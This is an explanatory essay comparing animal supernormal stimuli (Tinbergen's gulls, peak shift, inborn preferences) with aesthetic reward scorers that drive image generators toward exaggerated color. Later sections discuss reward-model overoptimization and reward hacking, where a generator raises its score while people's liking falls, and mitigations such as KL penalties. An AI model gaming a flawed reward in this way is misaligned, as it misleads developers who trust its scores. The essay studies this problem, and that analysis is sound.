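Tinbergen's gull work is less tidy than textbooks make it seem. Machteld (2013) recalls, in a blog post about her former doctoral adviser, Carel ten Cate, that Tinbergen left behind data sheets and models from the early experiments when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Ten Cate compared the sheets with Tinbergen's publications and found that the published accounts increasingly departed from the original data.

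The problem was an experiment on spot color, in which Tinbergen showed wild chicks model heads with red, black, blue, white or yellow spots. The textbook result is that chicks prefer red, but in the data he published in 1948, they pecked more at black than at red.

Talpa's *The red spot* reproduces a 2009 *Nature* news report by John Whitfield on what happened next. In 1949, Tinbergen blamed his method. He had shown the red spot far more often than the others, and he concluded that the chicks had got used to it and stopped pecking. He then compared red and black in equal numbers of trials, and the chicks preferred red. He used the result to calculate a correction factor and applied it to the original data, which reduced the apparent preference for colors other than red. He was open about the correction at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the corrected results as if they were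 the original data.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red spot more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, red was not the favorite. They then ran the experiment that Tinbergen had described in later accounts but never carried out, with every model shown equally often. Red came first, and the other models kept the same order as before. Tinbergen's guess about his error was therefore correct, although readers of his 1951 and 1953 books could not tell from them that he had adjusted the data.

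This correction concerned the color of the spot, not the banded rod, so it does not undermine the case for supernormal pecking. In the replication, extra exposure to the red model also caused a disproportionate drop in the chicks' interest in it. An animal's first response to a stimulus is therefore a poor guide to its lasting response, since the stimulus it prefers when all are shown equally often can become less attractive than another after many exposures.

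### Peak shift

Newly hatched gull chicks peck at red without having learned to. Animals can also learn to favor exaggerated stimuli through training. An animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often responds most to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one in the same direction as the rewarded one, but by more. Psychologists call this peak shift.

Hanson (1959) demonstrated peak shift in pigeons. He gave them food for pecking at a key lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometers. One group had only this training. Other groups also saw the key lit at a longer wavelength, between 555 and 590 nanometers, when pecking earned no food. Hanson then tested all the birds on a range of wavelengths. The birds trained only with the rewarded light pecked most at 550 nanometers. The others pecked most at around 540, although they had never been fed for pecking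 at that wavelength.

Kenneth Spence had already proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward builds a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Lack of reward builds a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way from the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's behavior depends on the difference between the two tendencies.

To see how this moves the peak, suppose both tendencies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0, with an excitatory curve of height 1, and the unrewarded stimulus at −1, with an inhibitory curve of height 0.5. The net response to a stimulus at x is

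$$f(x) = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}$$

| Stimulus | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The excitatory curve is flat at its top, so a small step to the right of 0 costs almost no excitation. The inhibitory curve is steep there, so the same step removes a good deal of inhibition. The net response rises until the two slopes cancel, which happens when

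$$x = 0.5\,(x+1)\,e^{-(x+0.5)}$$

The solution is about 0.29.

The size of the shift depends on the training. Moving the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to −2 reduces the shift to about 0.11, because little inhibition reaches the rewarded stimulus. Leaving it at −1 and raising the height of the inhibitory curve to 0.9 increases the shift to about 0.50. But if the curves are equally wide and the inhibitory curve is no taller than the excitatory one, the peak is always within one standard deviation of the rewarded stimulus. (If the unrewarded stimulus is at −d and x is at least 1, then 1 + d/x is less than e^(d/x), which is at most e^(dx), so the slope is negative everywhere past 1.) In Spence's account, then, training produces a mild exaggeration, and the response weakens for much more extreme stimuli.

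The account correctly predicts the direction of the shift but not the height of the peak. Subtracting inhibition can only lower a response, so the highest point in the example is 0.74 instead of 1. But Hanson's pigeons that had learned to tell the two lights apart pecked more at their peak than the other group did at theirs.

Peak shift can also be weak. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) used artificial flowers in six colors, labeled A to F and spaced about evenly according to how bees see color. Bumblebees learned that flowers of color C held sugar water and flowers of color F held plain water. In the test, every flower held plain water, and the researchers counted each bee's first 20 choices. Bees visited B, one step further from the unrewarded color, about as often as C, so their responses were lopsided but the peak did not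 clearly move. Other bees, trained on a rewarded color alone, showed no shift, as Spence's account predicts.

Ross-Smith notes that some biologists regard peak shift and inborn supernormal responses as essentially the same, while others place them on a continuum from learned to inherited. They differ at least in that peak shift exaggerates something the animal already knows, so it can't explain why female least auklets, whose own males have no crest, favor males with crests.

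### Explanations for inborn preferences

Staddon (1975) argued that natural selection can produce the same kind of lopsided response as training. Suppose a gull is choosing which objects to roll into its nest. Pebbles and broken or undersized eggs turn up from time to time, and gulls that preferred them would lose offspring, so selection removes that preference. Eggs twice the normal size never turn up, so a preference for them does no harm and selection leaves it in place.

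This argument is incomplete, because if selection never acted on giant eggs, gulls could also have ignored or feared them. To predict a preference, we have to assume that a response that rises through the natural range tends to keep rising beyond it. That's plausible, since animals usually respond in similar ways to similar things. But the absence of selection then explains only why the preference wasn't removed, while how far it extends depends on how the animal's nervous system generalizes.

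Cuckoos also pose a problem, because their hosts do encounter an extreme stimulus in nature. Ross-Smith gives them as a natural example of supernormal stimulation, since a cuckoo chick's large, colorful gape and intense begging stimulate its foster parents more than their own chicks do. Responding does the hosts great harm, so selection should favor hosts that don't respond. One possible answer is that a bird wary of intense begging would also starve its own hungriest chicks, so selection could preserve the response even when the extreme stimulus occurs.

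Enquist and Arak (1993) attributed responses to supernormal stimuli to the recognition process itself. They trained simple artificial neural networks to recognize images of a species and found that the networks also responded strongly to some images they had not been trained on, including exaggerated ones. According to Ross-Smith, in models of this kind the bias can drive the evolution of supernormal signals without any benefit to the animal that responds.

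A network with one unit shows how this can happen. Suppose it has to tell males with a tail of length 1 from females with a tail of length 0, and training leaves it with the output

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4x-2)}}$$

where x is tail length. The network gives males 0.88 and females 0.12, which is good enough to tell them apart. It also gives 0.998 to a tail of length 2, although no such tail appeared in training. Nothing in its task required a preference for longer tails. It simply learned which direction to go in, and had no reason to learn where to stop.

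Dawkins and Guilford (1995) questioned the approach in a paper titled *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* Their doubt was whether networks this simple tell us much about real nervous systems. The one-unit example shows why that matters. Suppose the network must also reject a second species, whose tails have length 2. One unit can't do this, because its output always rises with tail length, but a slightly larger network can learn to respond most strongly near 1. The exaggerated preference came from the limited training examples and the simple design, not from recognition as such. Defenders can reply that no animal meets every possible stimulus, so some biases will always remain. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the remaining biases will favor exaggeration. (The argument applies more directly to aesthetic scorers, which really are trained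 networks.)

Other biologists look for a sensory bias, a preference that comes from senses or tastes an animal already had for another reason. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, use the term only for biases in the sense organs, which they distinguish from biases in neural processing and learned biases. Species that have the preference but not the trait are good evidence that the bias came first. Male túngara frogs, for example, add a suffix to their mating call. Ross-Smith describes a related species whose males never make this sound but whose females prefer calls that include it, which suggests that the preference is older than the suffix.

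Several of these explanations can account for the gull chicks' behavior. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the red spot looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this with 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. She showed them a flat cardboard head in profile, a cardboard view of a head from below, and the banded rod. She found little support for their idea, which also fails to explain why chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls, whose parents have no red spot, respond supernormally.

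Ross-Smith proposes instead that the rod looks like food. In a chick's first week, its parents bring it more soft food, especially worms and small fish, and some of these animals are thin, reddish and ringed. In her feeding tests, chicks chose food items that were red, thin or striped. She also cites Conover and Miller, who found that chicks peeped at models of heads but were fairly quiet when pecking at rods. Chicks call when a parent is near, so Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks mistook the rods for food. Ross-Smith considers the evidence incomplete, and she could not rule out that the response is an accident of how the chicks' nervous system works.

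If she is right about food, the most famous supernormal stimulus may be a good imitation of a worm rather than an exaggerated parent. The chicks would then be pecking at the rod and the bill for different reasons, and their stronger response to the rod would be weak evidence of a preference for exaggeration.

A preference for more of something can also be useful. Birds can't make carotenoids, the pigments behind many reds and yellows, and have to get them from food. When researchers gave male yellow-legged gulls extra carotenoids, the males grew larger red bill spots. A large spot is therefore a sign of a well-fed gull, and a mate that prefers the largest spot may be choosing well. Lindsay and colleagues nevertheless propose that biologists should start by assuming that a bias in the receiver is enough to begin and drive exaggeration, and should add benefits to the explanation only when there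 is evidence for them. This is a reasonable default for research, but it does not show that most preferences for exaggerated traits are useless.

### How far preferences extend

These explanations make it important to know whether a response keeps rising or eventually declines. Biologists measure this with a preference function, a curve showing how strongly an individual responds as one feature varies. They call a preference open-ended if the response doesn't decline within the range they tested, though it could still decline outside that range.

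*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (Bose, Windorfer and colleagues, 2020) measured these curves in a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that lives and breeds in empty snail shells. The researchers scanned a shell and printed plastic copies that varied in overall size, length, width of the opening, or intactness. For the first three features, the copies ranged from three standard deviations below the average wild shell to three above it. In each test, a fish spent 20 hours in a tank with seven copies. The researchers assigned 20 fish to each feature and tested nearly all of them four times.

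| Feature | Average peak | Strength of preference | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Length | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Width of opening | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Intactness | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The peak is the most preferred value, in standard deviations above the average (or the equivalent rank on a seven-step scale for intactness). Strength is how steeply the curve falls away from the peak, and tolerance is how wide a range of values the fish accepted. All four average peaks were higher than random choice would produce, and Bose and colleagues conclude that the preferences were open-ended. But for the width of the opening, neither strength nor tolerance differed from what random choice would produce, so the fish seem to have cared much less about it.

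The fish therefore preferred the largest shells they were offered, but those were only about as large as the largest shells in nature. The longest of 113 wild shells measured 60 millimeters, and a shell three standard deviations longer than average would measure about 61. The study shows a preference for the extreme end of the natural range, but not whether the fish would choose or avoid an even bigger shell. Bose and colleagues note this too, and suggest testing more extreme shells for supernormal preferences.

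They also tested a shell that coiled to the left instead of the right, which the fish would almost never encounter. Of the 34 fish that made a choice, 28 took the normal shell. Like the result with the square eggs, this suggests that animals don't favor a stimulus just because it is unusual.

Gull chicks provide clearer cases of a preference that stops rising. Ross-Smith found that chicks pecked less at small red spots than at medium ones, but no more at large spots than at medium ones. Both the medium and large spots were within the natural range, and she concludes that a spot only needs to pass a certain size. She also tested rods from 1 to 12 millimeters in diameter and chose 3 millimeters for her later experiments based on the results, so although chicks prefer thin rods, the thinnest was apparently not the best.

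A preference can also change within days. Ross-Smith compared flat cardboard heads, three-dimensional models and real heads, using the chicks' weight as a rough measure of age. Younger chicks responded well to the flat heads, perhaps because the sharp edges and strong contrast are easy to see. As chicks grew, they pecked less at the flat heads and more at the realistic ones. Ross-Smith thinks this is probably because they had learned what their parents looked like. A simplified stimulus can therefore lose its early appeal, but she didn't follow individual chicks' responses to the red rod in this comparison, so it doesn't show that supernormal preferences in general wear off with experience.

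### Art, faces and food

*The Science of Art* (1999), by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein, extends these ideas to people and argues that peak shift underlies much of what they enjoy in art. A rat trained with food to choose a rectangle over a square will choose a longer, thinner rectangle over the original one. Ramachandran and Hirstein think that art affects viewers in a similar way. A caricaturist exaggerates the ways a face differs from the average, and the result can look more like the person than a photograph does. They explain the narrow waist and full hips of an Indian bronze goddess in the same way, saying that the sculptor exaggerated the differences between a woman's body and a man's.

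The theory accounts well for caricature, but it is hard to see what feature a quiet still life exaggerates, and the philosopher John Hyman has objected that the theory generalizes from a narrow set of examples. The mechanism is also a problem, because the direction of a peak shift depends on where the unrewarded stimulus lies. The experimenter chose the square as that stimulus for the rat, but nobody does this for a person looking at a painting, so a theorist can pick whichever contrast fits the exaggeration in the finished work. The theory can then fit almost any exaggeration without predicting which ones people will like. And if Spence's account is roughly right, peak shift should produce only modest exaggeration, while art often goes much further.

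Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted and drawn portraits from across the history of art with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age. The portraits had larger, rounder eyes and fuller, rounder lips. They also asked 42 art students to draw themselves once with a mirror and once from memory, and found larger, rounder eyes and lips in these self-portraits too. The study didn't measure what viewers prefer, although Ross-Smith cites it as evidence that people prefer exaggerated features. The artists may have been flattering their sitters, following a convention, or drawing eyes too large because eyes are what they look at most.

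Cosmetic medicine gives some reason to think that people's preference for exaggerated facial features has a limit. In *Neuroaesthetics*, the cosmetic clinicians Dayan and Fabi (2026) argue that slightly enhancing an attractive feature, such as making lips fuller, pleases people, but enhancing it past what seems biologically plausible makes a face look wrong. This is informed opinion, since their article is a narrative review with no new data. They do cite observers' ratings of patients who had received facial filler, in which only natural-looking results were associated with higher attractiveness. They also describe an experiment by Sakano and colleagues in which participants rated radiant skin as most attractive, oily, shiny skin next, and matte skin last, so more shine was not always better.

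The argument about food is closer to Staddon's. In *Waistland* (2007), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett describes junk food as an exaggerated stimulus for our cravings for sugar, fat and salt. When these were scarce, our ancestors could rarely eat too much of them, so selection had little opportunity to limit the cravings. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on conditions that nobody can now observe. It also doesn't imply that people always want more. In taste tests, people usually like a drink more as researchers add sugar, until it becomes too sweet. Food companies call the best-liked sweetness the bliss point. It may well be sweeter than most of what our ancestors ate, but to show that it is supernormal, researchers would need to compare it with the sweetness of the foods that our taste for sugar evolved to help us find.

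## The view that exaggeration follows from how evaluators learn

Suppose a drinks company tested its recipes only up to half the bliss point. The sweeter of two drinks would win nearly every comparison, and a model fitted to the results would predict that more sugar is better. The data would include no drink that was too sweet, so the model would probably give its highest scores to syrup.

One view of the AI look is that aesthetic scorers learn about color, gloss and background blur from examples in which more of a feature usually wins and few images have too much. Training then pushes the generator toward amounts of these features that few examples cover. If this is right, we should expect exaggeration from any evaluator that learns this way, even if it has no unusual fault.

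### Why the trend outruns the data

On this view, the pictures that people judge are rarely garish, because a typical snapshot is duller and flatter than its owner would like, and people who edit their photographs mostly stop before the result looks wrong. Stronger color therefore usually goes with a better rating, and the garish pictures are too few to affect the fit much. A scorer trained on these ratings is much like the one-unit network that gave its highest outputs to tails longer than any it had seen.

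The feature may not be one that people care about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that a text scorer may learn that length predicts preference. Background blur could play the same role for images, since it is common in photographs taken with good lenses by photographers who own them. A scorer could then reward the blur even though people liked those photographs for other qualities.

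Optimization makes this worse because it changes which images the scorer evaluates. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a scorer predicts preferences on its training examples and how well it predicts them on the optimized generator's outputs.

The best direct evidence for this comes from text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained a scorer on people's choices between summaries, optimized a language model against it to different degrees, and had people judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the scorer predicted, and eventually they preferred the ones with lower scores. The researchers say that their scorer had limited capacity and learned from a small number of comparisons within a fairly narrow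 range of summaries. This fits the extrapolation argument, but we can't tell how much of the effect came from the narrow range and how much from the limited capacity. Image scorers may also have learned from a wider range of examples, since photo-contest sites probably have plenty of overprocessed pictures.

A scorer's errors outside its data may be too low as often as too high, but the two kinds of error have different effects. If the score for color starts to fall too early as color gets stronger, training stops while the pictures still look ordinary, and nobody notices. If it falls too late, or never, training pushes the color past what people like. A scorer with many features and an equal chance of either error on each would therefore still produce a generator that visibly overdoes some of them.

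If this view is right, the exaggerated features should be ones that went with higher ratings in the scorer's training data, so optimizing against scorers with different training should exaggerate different features. The Janus-Pro experiments fit this prediction, since only the runs that used HPSv2 produced oversaturated color. But the argument also depends on HPSv2's training data having lacked oversaturated pictures, which those experiments don't show.

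### A worked example

Let s be the saturation of an image, on a scale where zero is a muted picture instead of a gray one, so that values below zero are possible. Suppose people's real liking is

$$L(s) = 4s - 2s^2$$

Liking rises to a peak of 2 at s = 1 and then falls. Before training, the values of s for the generator's images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so only about one image in 740 is past the peak. People have rated a large sample of these images.

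The scorer is the straight line that best fits these ratings. When the data follow a bell curve, the slope of the best line is the average slope of the true curve. The slope of L is 4 − 4s, which averages 4 − 4(0.4) = 2.4. The line also passes through the average rating, 1.20, at the average saturation, so the score is

$$r(s) = 1.20 + 2.4\,(s - 0.4)$$

On the starting images this is an excellent scorer. It accounts for about 95% of the variation in liking, and it ranks almost every pair correctly. To see why, write the difference in liking between two images as

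$$L(s_1) - L(s_2) = (s_1 - s_2)\,\bigl(4 - 2(s_1 + s_2)\bigr)$$

The more saturated image is the better one unless the two saturations add up to more than 2. The sum exceeds 2 in about one random pair in 90,000, so a set of 798,000 comparisons, the size of HPSv2's, would contain about nine such pairs. People would be nearly indifferent between the two images in most of them. A developer who tested the scorer on held-out pairs from the same generator would therefore get no warning.

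The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the starting distribution by an exponential of the score. Multiplying a bell curve with a variance of 0.04 by an exponential with slope 2.4/β gives another bell curve of the same width, and its mean is higher by

$$0.04 \times \frac{2.4}{\beta} = \frac{0.096}{\beta}$$

At a mean saturation of m, average liking is 4m − 2m² − 0.08. (The 0.08 is the cost of the spread, because liking curves downward.)

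| Penalty weight β | Average saturation | Average score | Average liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.16 | 1.0 | 2.64 | 1.92 |
| 0.08 | 1.6 | 4.08 | 1.20 |
| 0.048 | 2.4 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

With β at 0.16, training works very well, and the average image is exactly at the peak of people's liking. Halving β eliminates the gain. When β is cut further to 0.048, people like the images far less than they did before training, but the average score is at its highest. The developer sees only the scores, which keep rising after the images pass the peak.

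The example also reproduces a curve from the earlier experiments on text. Two bell curves of equal width have a KL divergence equal to the squared shift between their means divided by twice the variance. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in liking comes out as

$$R(d) = d\,(0.68 - 0.16\,d)$$

This has the same form as the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to best-of-n selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A straight-line scorer and a liking curve with a peak are therefore enough to produce that shape, though the match doesn't show that they produced it in those experiments.

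The example's weak point is its assumption that the scorer fits a straight line. The ratings contain some evidence of the peak, because liking already flattens within the starting range. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose an image at 0.1 over one at 0 about 59% of the time, but an image at 0.8 over one at 0.7 only 52.5% of the time. With enough data, a scorer that could fit a parabola would recover L, including the location of its peak, even with hardly any images beyond that peak.

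In practice nobody knows that the true curve is a parabola. A curve that keeps rising slowly past 1 and one that turns down could fit the same ratings almost equally well, and the network's design would largely determine which one it learned. The argument is therefore strongest for linear scorers such as the LAION predictor, and weaker for scorers built on large vision-language models, which can fit a curve that turns down and may already have learned something about overprocessed pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a similar concession about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It calls the law a useful warning but "not a theorem about every reward model".

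### Images that excite neurons more than natural ones

Neuroscientists can test this kind of extrapolation directly. They train a network to predict how strongly a neuron responds to an image, search for the image with the highest predicted response, and show it to the animal.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, did this for V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. The ordinary images were 640 gray-scale pictures of objects on random natural backgrounds, shown to three macaques, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later study that reused the recordings. The optimized images did not look like any natural object. They drove 68% of the recording sites beyond the levels the ordinary images produced, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

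According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the synthetic images made the neurons about 40% more active on average than natural images did. But the network's predictions were only about 54% accurate for the synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones. The network was much less reliable outside its training data but usually right that its images would excite the neurons, so an evaluator can extrapolate poorly and still get the direction right.

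Walker and Sinz led a similar study in mice, *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five awake mice, trained a network on the responses to 5,000 natural images, and used it to build an image that would excite each of 150 neurons per mouse as much as possible. In one mouse, they compared each artificial image with the best natural patch from 5,000 new images, cropped and adjusted to the same size, position and contrast. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more to the artificial image, and the difference was statistically significant for 52 of them. Another 11 responded significantly more to the natural patch.

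Because the team equalized contrast, the artificial images didn't evoke stronger responses just by being more intense. The best natural patches also looked strikingly like them, so the features these neurons respond to are common in ordinary scenes. The optimized images are therefore less like a giant egg than they first appear. For these neurons, the most effective image seems to be a cleaner version of a common pattern, and none of its features need exceed their natural range.

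In both studies, a network chose the images. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, instead selected images by how strongly a neuron responded to them. They started with 40 images made from random textures, showed them to a monkey, and kept the ten that made the neuron fire most. They then bred 30 new images from the set and repeated the process for up to 250 generations. In 25 of 46 experiments, the neurons' strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of those 25. Because no learned scorer was used to select the images, a scorer's errors can't explain the result.

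When Ponce and colleagues tried their method on an artificial network that classifies images, most of the evolved images activated their target units more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs. The image that most strongly activates an evaluator can therefore lie outside a very large collection of ordinary images, whether the evaluator is a neuron or part of a trained network.

But an unnatural image isn't necessarily effective. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a later study, compared random changes to a neuron's best image with variants designed to keep the neuron active. The randomly changed images produced only 55% of the response that the designed variants did, even though the designed variants differed more from the best image, pixel by pixel. Random exploration would rarely find images like the designed variants, which optimization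 searches for directly.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports the most striking number but has the weakest link to real brains. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts brain-scan responses to video. Bladon and Bent optimized still images to raise its predicted response in the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, while keeping the predicted response elsewhere low.

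| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized pattern | 0.339 |

The optimized pattern has about four times the predicted response of the photograph. But the study used only one photograph, and a search through thousands might have found a much stronger one. The ratio also depends on the baseline, and falls to about 3.6 when measured from the response to noise. Most importantly, Bladon and Bent never showed the pattern to anyone, so their result is about the network, not the face area itself. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* reports the kind of check their study lacks. In that work, a model was used to pick natural images and generate synthetic ones for particular brain regions, and people's measured responses matched the intended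 patterns well.

These studies measure or predict activity, not liking. A monkey whose V4 neurons fire 40% faster may find the picture dull or unpleasant. The experiments make it plausible that strong optimization regularly produces unnatural images, but they can't show that anyone would want to look at them.

### How far the comparison with animals holds

Writers apply the language of supernormal stimuli to different things. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) discusses machine learning that maximizes engagement. He describes click-bait and endless feeds as super-stimuli, which exploit instincts without delivering the benefits those instincts evolved to provide. Ponce and colleagues use "super stimuli" for images that strongly excite units in an artificial network, and Bladon and Bent use "adversarial super-stimuli" for patterns like the face in their study. Bashivan and colleagues, Walker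 and Sinz, and the studies of text scorers supply evidence but don't make the comparison. Applying it to aesthetic scorers is an inference from these related cases.

The gull and the scorer are most alike in their one-sided experience. In Staddon's account, nothing removes the gull's preference for giant eggs because it never encounters them. In the worked example, almost nothing in the ratings corrects the rising score because oversaturated images almost never appear. Both evaluators respond in a way that works over the range they have encountered, and their responses beyond that range depend on how they generalize.

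Peak shift is a looser match because, in Spence's account, the response peaks and soon falls again, while a linear scorer has no peak. If a real scorer behaved more like Hanson's pigeons, training against it would make pictures mildly exaggerated, and the exaggeration would then stop growing. How far it goes therefore depends on how the score changes as exaggeration increases, which we can't determine from experiments on gulls or pigeons.

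Developers can also correct a scorer much faster than selection can correct a gull. Suppose the developer in the worked example collects new ratings after average saturation has reached 1.6. The average slope of liking there is 4 − 4(1.6) = −2.4, so a line fitted to the new ratings would push the generator back towards less color. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the problem as one of static learned models, and a scorer that developers keep retraining isn't static. Selection can change a gull's preferences too, but only over generations and only if giant eggs start to appear. So even if the one-sided experience is the normal starting point, it need not be permanent.

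A deeper problem with the comparison is that optimization can change far more than Tinbergen and Perdeck did. They chose which features to vary, so whatever the chicks preferred had to exaggerate or simplify features they had in mind. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 adjustable values. Optimization can change all of them at once, and some combinations of changes raise a score without strengthening any feature that a person would recognize.

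Bladon and Bent's color images may combine exaggeration, like that of the painted rod, with patterns that exaggerate nothing. Allowing color tripled the number of values that the optimizer could adjust. The predicted response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent think the texture excites the network without making the picture more face-like. They also found that the image with the highest predicted response wasn't clearly the one that looked most like a face.

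For aesthetic scorers, the extrapolation argument is a natural explanation for saturated color, since people often like more color up to a point, but it doesn't explain duplicated limbs.

### Whether people share the exaggeration

The chick is the only evaluator in a gull experiment, while image training has both the scorer and the person looking at the picture. Either could respond to exaggeration as the chick does. If only the scorer does, the exaggeration is scorer-only. If people do too, because their own taste also formed among pictures and scenes that were seldom so colorful, it is shared. The comparison with gulls fits both cases.

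In Lehman's account, people are in the chick's position. He argues that the usual practice of inferring what people want from what they choose becomes unreliable once designers can engineer super-stimuli, because people may choose things that don't meet their needs. To illustrate this, he built a simulated world in which an agent looks for ways to satisfy its needs. The harmful version adds sources of belonging that attract the agent more but satisfy it more slowly. Since Lehman built this gap between attraction and benefit into the simulation, it shows how such a gap could do harm, but it isn't evidence that generated images have one.

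The training data can't settle the question either, as the worked example shows. Suppose people's liking followed the scorer's straight line, with no peak. They would have ranked the starting images in the same order as before, except for that one pair in 90,000. The fitted scorer, the optimized images and their scores would all be the same. But average liking in the last row of the table would be 6.00 instead of −2.00.

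Whether the exaggeration counts as shared or scorer-only also depends on which images people compare. If training stopped at an average saturation of 1.4, average liking would be 1.60. That is above the starting value of 1.20, so the exaggeration would count as shared when compared with the original images. But average liking was 1.92 when the same generator's average saturation was 1.0, so the color added after that point would be scorer-only.

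## The view that better scorers and limits on training can remove it

In the worked example, people ended up disliking the images because the developer fitted a straight line to a curved preference and then set the penalty too low. Many engineers explain the AI look similarly, blaming faults in particular scorers and training that ran too long, both of which a developer can fix. If they are right, strong optimization departs from what people like only when a developer does it badly.

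Differences between scorers support this view. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 favors reddish tones, PickScore favors purple images and ImageReward favors overexposed areas. All three learned from people's choices, and people are unlikely to want pictures that are redder, more purple and overexposed, so at least some of the strange color must come from the individual scorers. But the paper also cites findings that these scorers tend to favor smooth images with little detail. Smoothness is part of the AI look, and a bias that several scorers share is harder to attribute to a fault in one of them.

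### Keeping the generator near its starting point

The simplest repair is to keep the generator from moving too far from the original model. A developer can end training early, before the images deteriorate, or add a KL penalty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Flow-GRPO*, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, each with and without the penalty. One task was to pass GenEval, in which an object detector checks the number, color and position of objects. The others were to write a given text on a sign and to raise PickScore. The researchers then scored images the trained generators made from a separate, varied set of prompts.

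| Training task | KL penalty | Task score | LAION aesthetic score | Technical quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text on signs | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
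| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The untrained generator scored 0.63 on GenEval. Both trained versions reached 0.95, but the one without the penalty lost much of its image quality. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different kind of generator. That generator reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps with or without a penalty, and the penalty significantly improved most of its other scores.

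The penalty lowers the score so little because GenEval depends on which objects appear and hardly at all on texture or light. Many distributions of images would average 0.95. Among those, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model does best on the penalized objective, so the penalty removes changes that don't raise the score.

A KL penalty can't remove changes that raise the score. If an aesthetic scorer rewards strong color, training still pushes the generator towards strong color, and the penalty only limits how far it moves in that direction. This is the usual objection to KL penalties, and the PickScore runs are consistent with it. With the penalty, the generator kept 94% of the gain in PickScore and 70% of the rise in the LAION score. If PickScore does favor purple, most of the purple may have stayed too. The penalty did prevent diversity collapse. Without it, the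 generator settled on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

Liu and colleagues say that a penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because a generator with a well-chosen penalty can reach the full reward and still keep its image quality. For text, however, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a penalty gave no better gold score than early stopping at the same distance from the starting model. The difference may come from the rewards, since a score for overall text quality is affected by more kinds of change than a score for counting giraffes is.

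The penalty makes training longer, and setting its weight takes some trial and error. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, object that a penalty also limits how much training can improve the images. All the scores in the table come from automatic measures, so they don't show whether people would agree with either side.

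*GRPO-Guard* (2025) repairs another limit, the clipping rule that is supposed to stop any single update from changing an image's probability too much, but acknowledges that this can't fully eliminate reward hacking caused by the scorer's own limitations. Another fault is in how the generator produces its training images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called CPS, whose developers found that too much randomness during sampling leaves noise in the images. A scorer may then reward this noise as fine texture.

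### Subtracting a scorer's biases

Shen and colleagues change the direction of training instead. For a CLIP-based scorer, write f(x) for the image embedding and c for the prompt embedding. The researchers score every image twice, adding to the prompt a phrase for a quality they want, such as realism, and then a phrase for one they don't want. They train on the difference,

$$f(x)\cdot c_1 - f(x)\cdot c_2 = f(x)\cdot(c_1 - c_2)$$

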